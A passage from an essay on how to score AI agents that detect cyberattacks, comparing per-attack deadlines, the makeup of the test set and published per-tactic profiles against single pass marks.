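The third option is to score attacks instead of tactics, and count an attack as detected only if the agent finds it before a set stage. Suppose every attack goes through Execution, Discovery, Credential Access and Exfiltration, in that order, and each agent detects each stage independently of the others, with probability equal to its recall for that tactic.

| Must detect the attack before | A | B |
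|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 90% | 55% |
| Credential Access | 99% | 80% |
| Exfiltration | 99.4% | 91.2% |

With a 90% pass mark, Agent A passes whichever deadline the evaluator picks, while Agent B passes only if the deadline is the theft itself. The formula from the EPR test gives a similar result if it counts only reported attacks, since these agents don't block anything. Agent A would have detected 90% of attacks by the end of phase 1 and 99.4% by the end of phases 2 and 3, for a score of 96%. Agent B would score 81%, below the 92% mark. Agent A would therefore pass despite detecting no Exfiltration, and Agent B would fail. The 50% per-tactic minimum gives the opposite result for both agents.

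The result depends on which attacks are in the test. Of attacks that use only Credential Access and Exfiltration, A detects 40% before the theft and B detects 57%. If these make up a fifth of the test, A's overall rate falls to 88% and B's to 84%, so both fail a 90% threshold. If they make up more than about a third, B's overall rate is higher than A's. An evaluator who includes mostly long, noisy attacks will therefore favour agents like A, perhaps without meaning to. The choice of attacks is also harder for readers to notice than a printed list of weights.

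Scoring whole attacks also leaves fewer results to count. The Cyber Defense Benchmark has 26 campaigns, so each would be worth almost 4 percentage points, and an agent would have to detect 24 to reach 90%. The benchmark also has agents search a log after the attack is over. An evaluator could compare the time of the earliest event an agent flagged with the time of the theft, but the agent may have spotted that event only because it could see what happened next. To test for timely detection, the evaluator would have to feed the log to the agent bit by bit, as a SOC would receive it.

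### A profile without a verdict

The last option is to publish each agent's recall on every tactic, its false alarms and the attacks it missed, and let buyers decide. A company that already has a good tool for detecting data theft could then choose Agent A and one without such a tool could choose Agent B, whereas no single pass mark would suit both companies.

MITRE's refusal to rank products shows the main drawback of publishing results without a total score. Vendors calculated their own percentages, and buyers saw several claims of 100%. Small companies without a threat hunter are the most likely to want an agent that works unsupervised, and they would have the most trouble interpreting a table of 13 recalls with margins of error.

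An evaluator can publish a verdict together with the details. In another 2026 test, nine products earned a certificate for detecting multi-stage attacks, and AV-Comparatives put the full test report online (AV-Comparatives, *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026*, 2026). Buyers can read the report, although many will probably look only at the certificate. If the evaluator gives no verdict, the company that deploys the agent still has to decide what is good enough, and nobody outside the company may ever see its pass rule.
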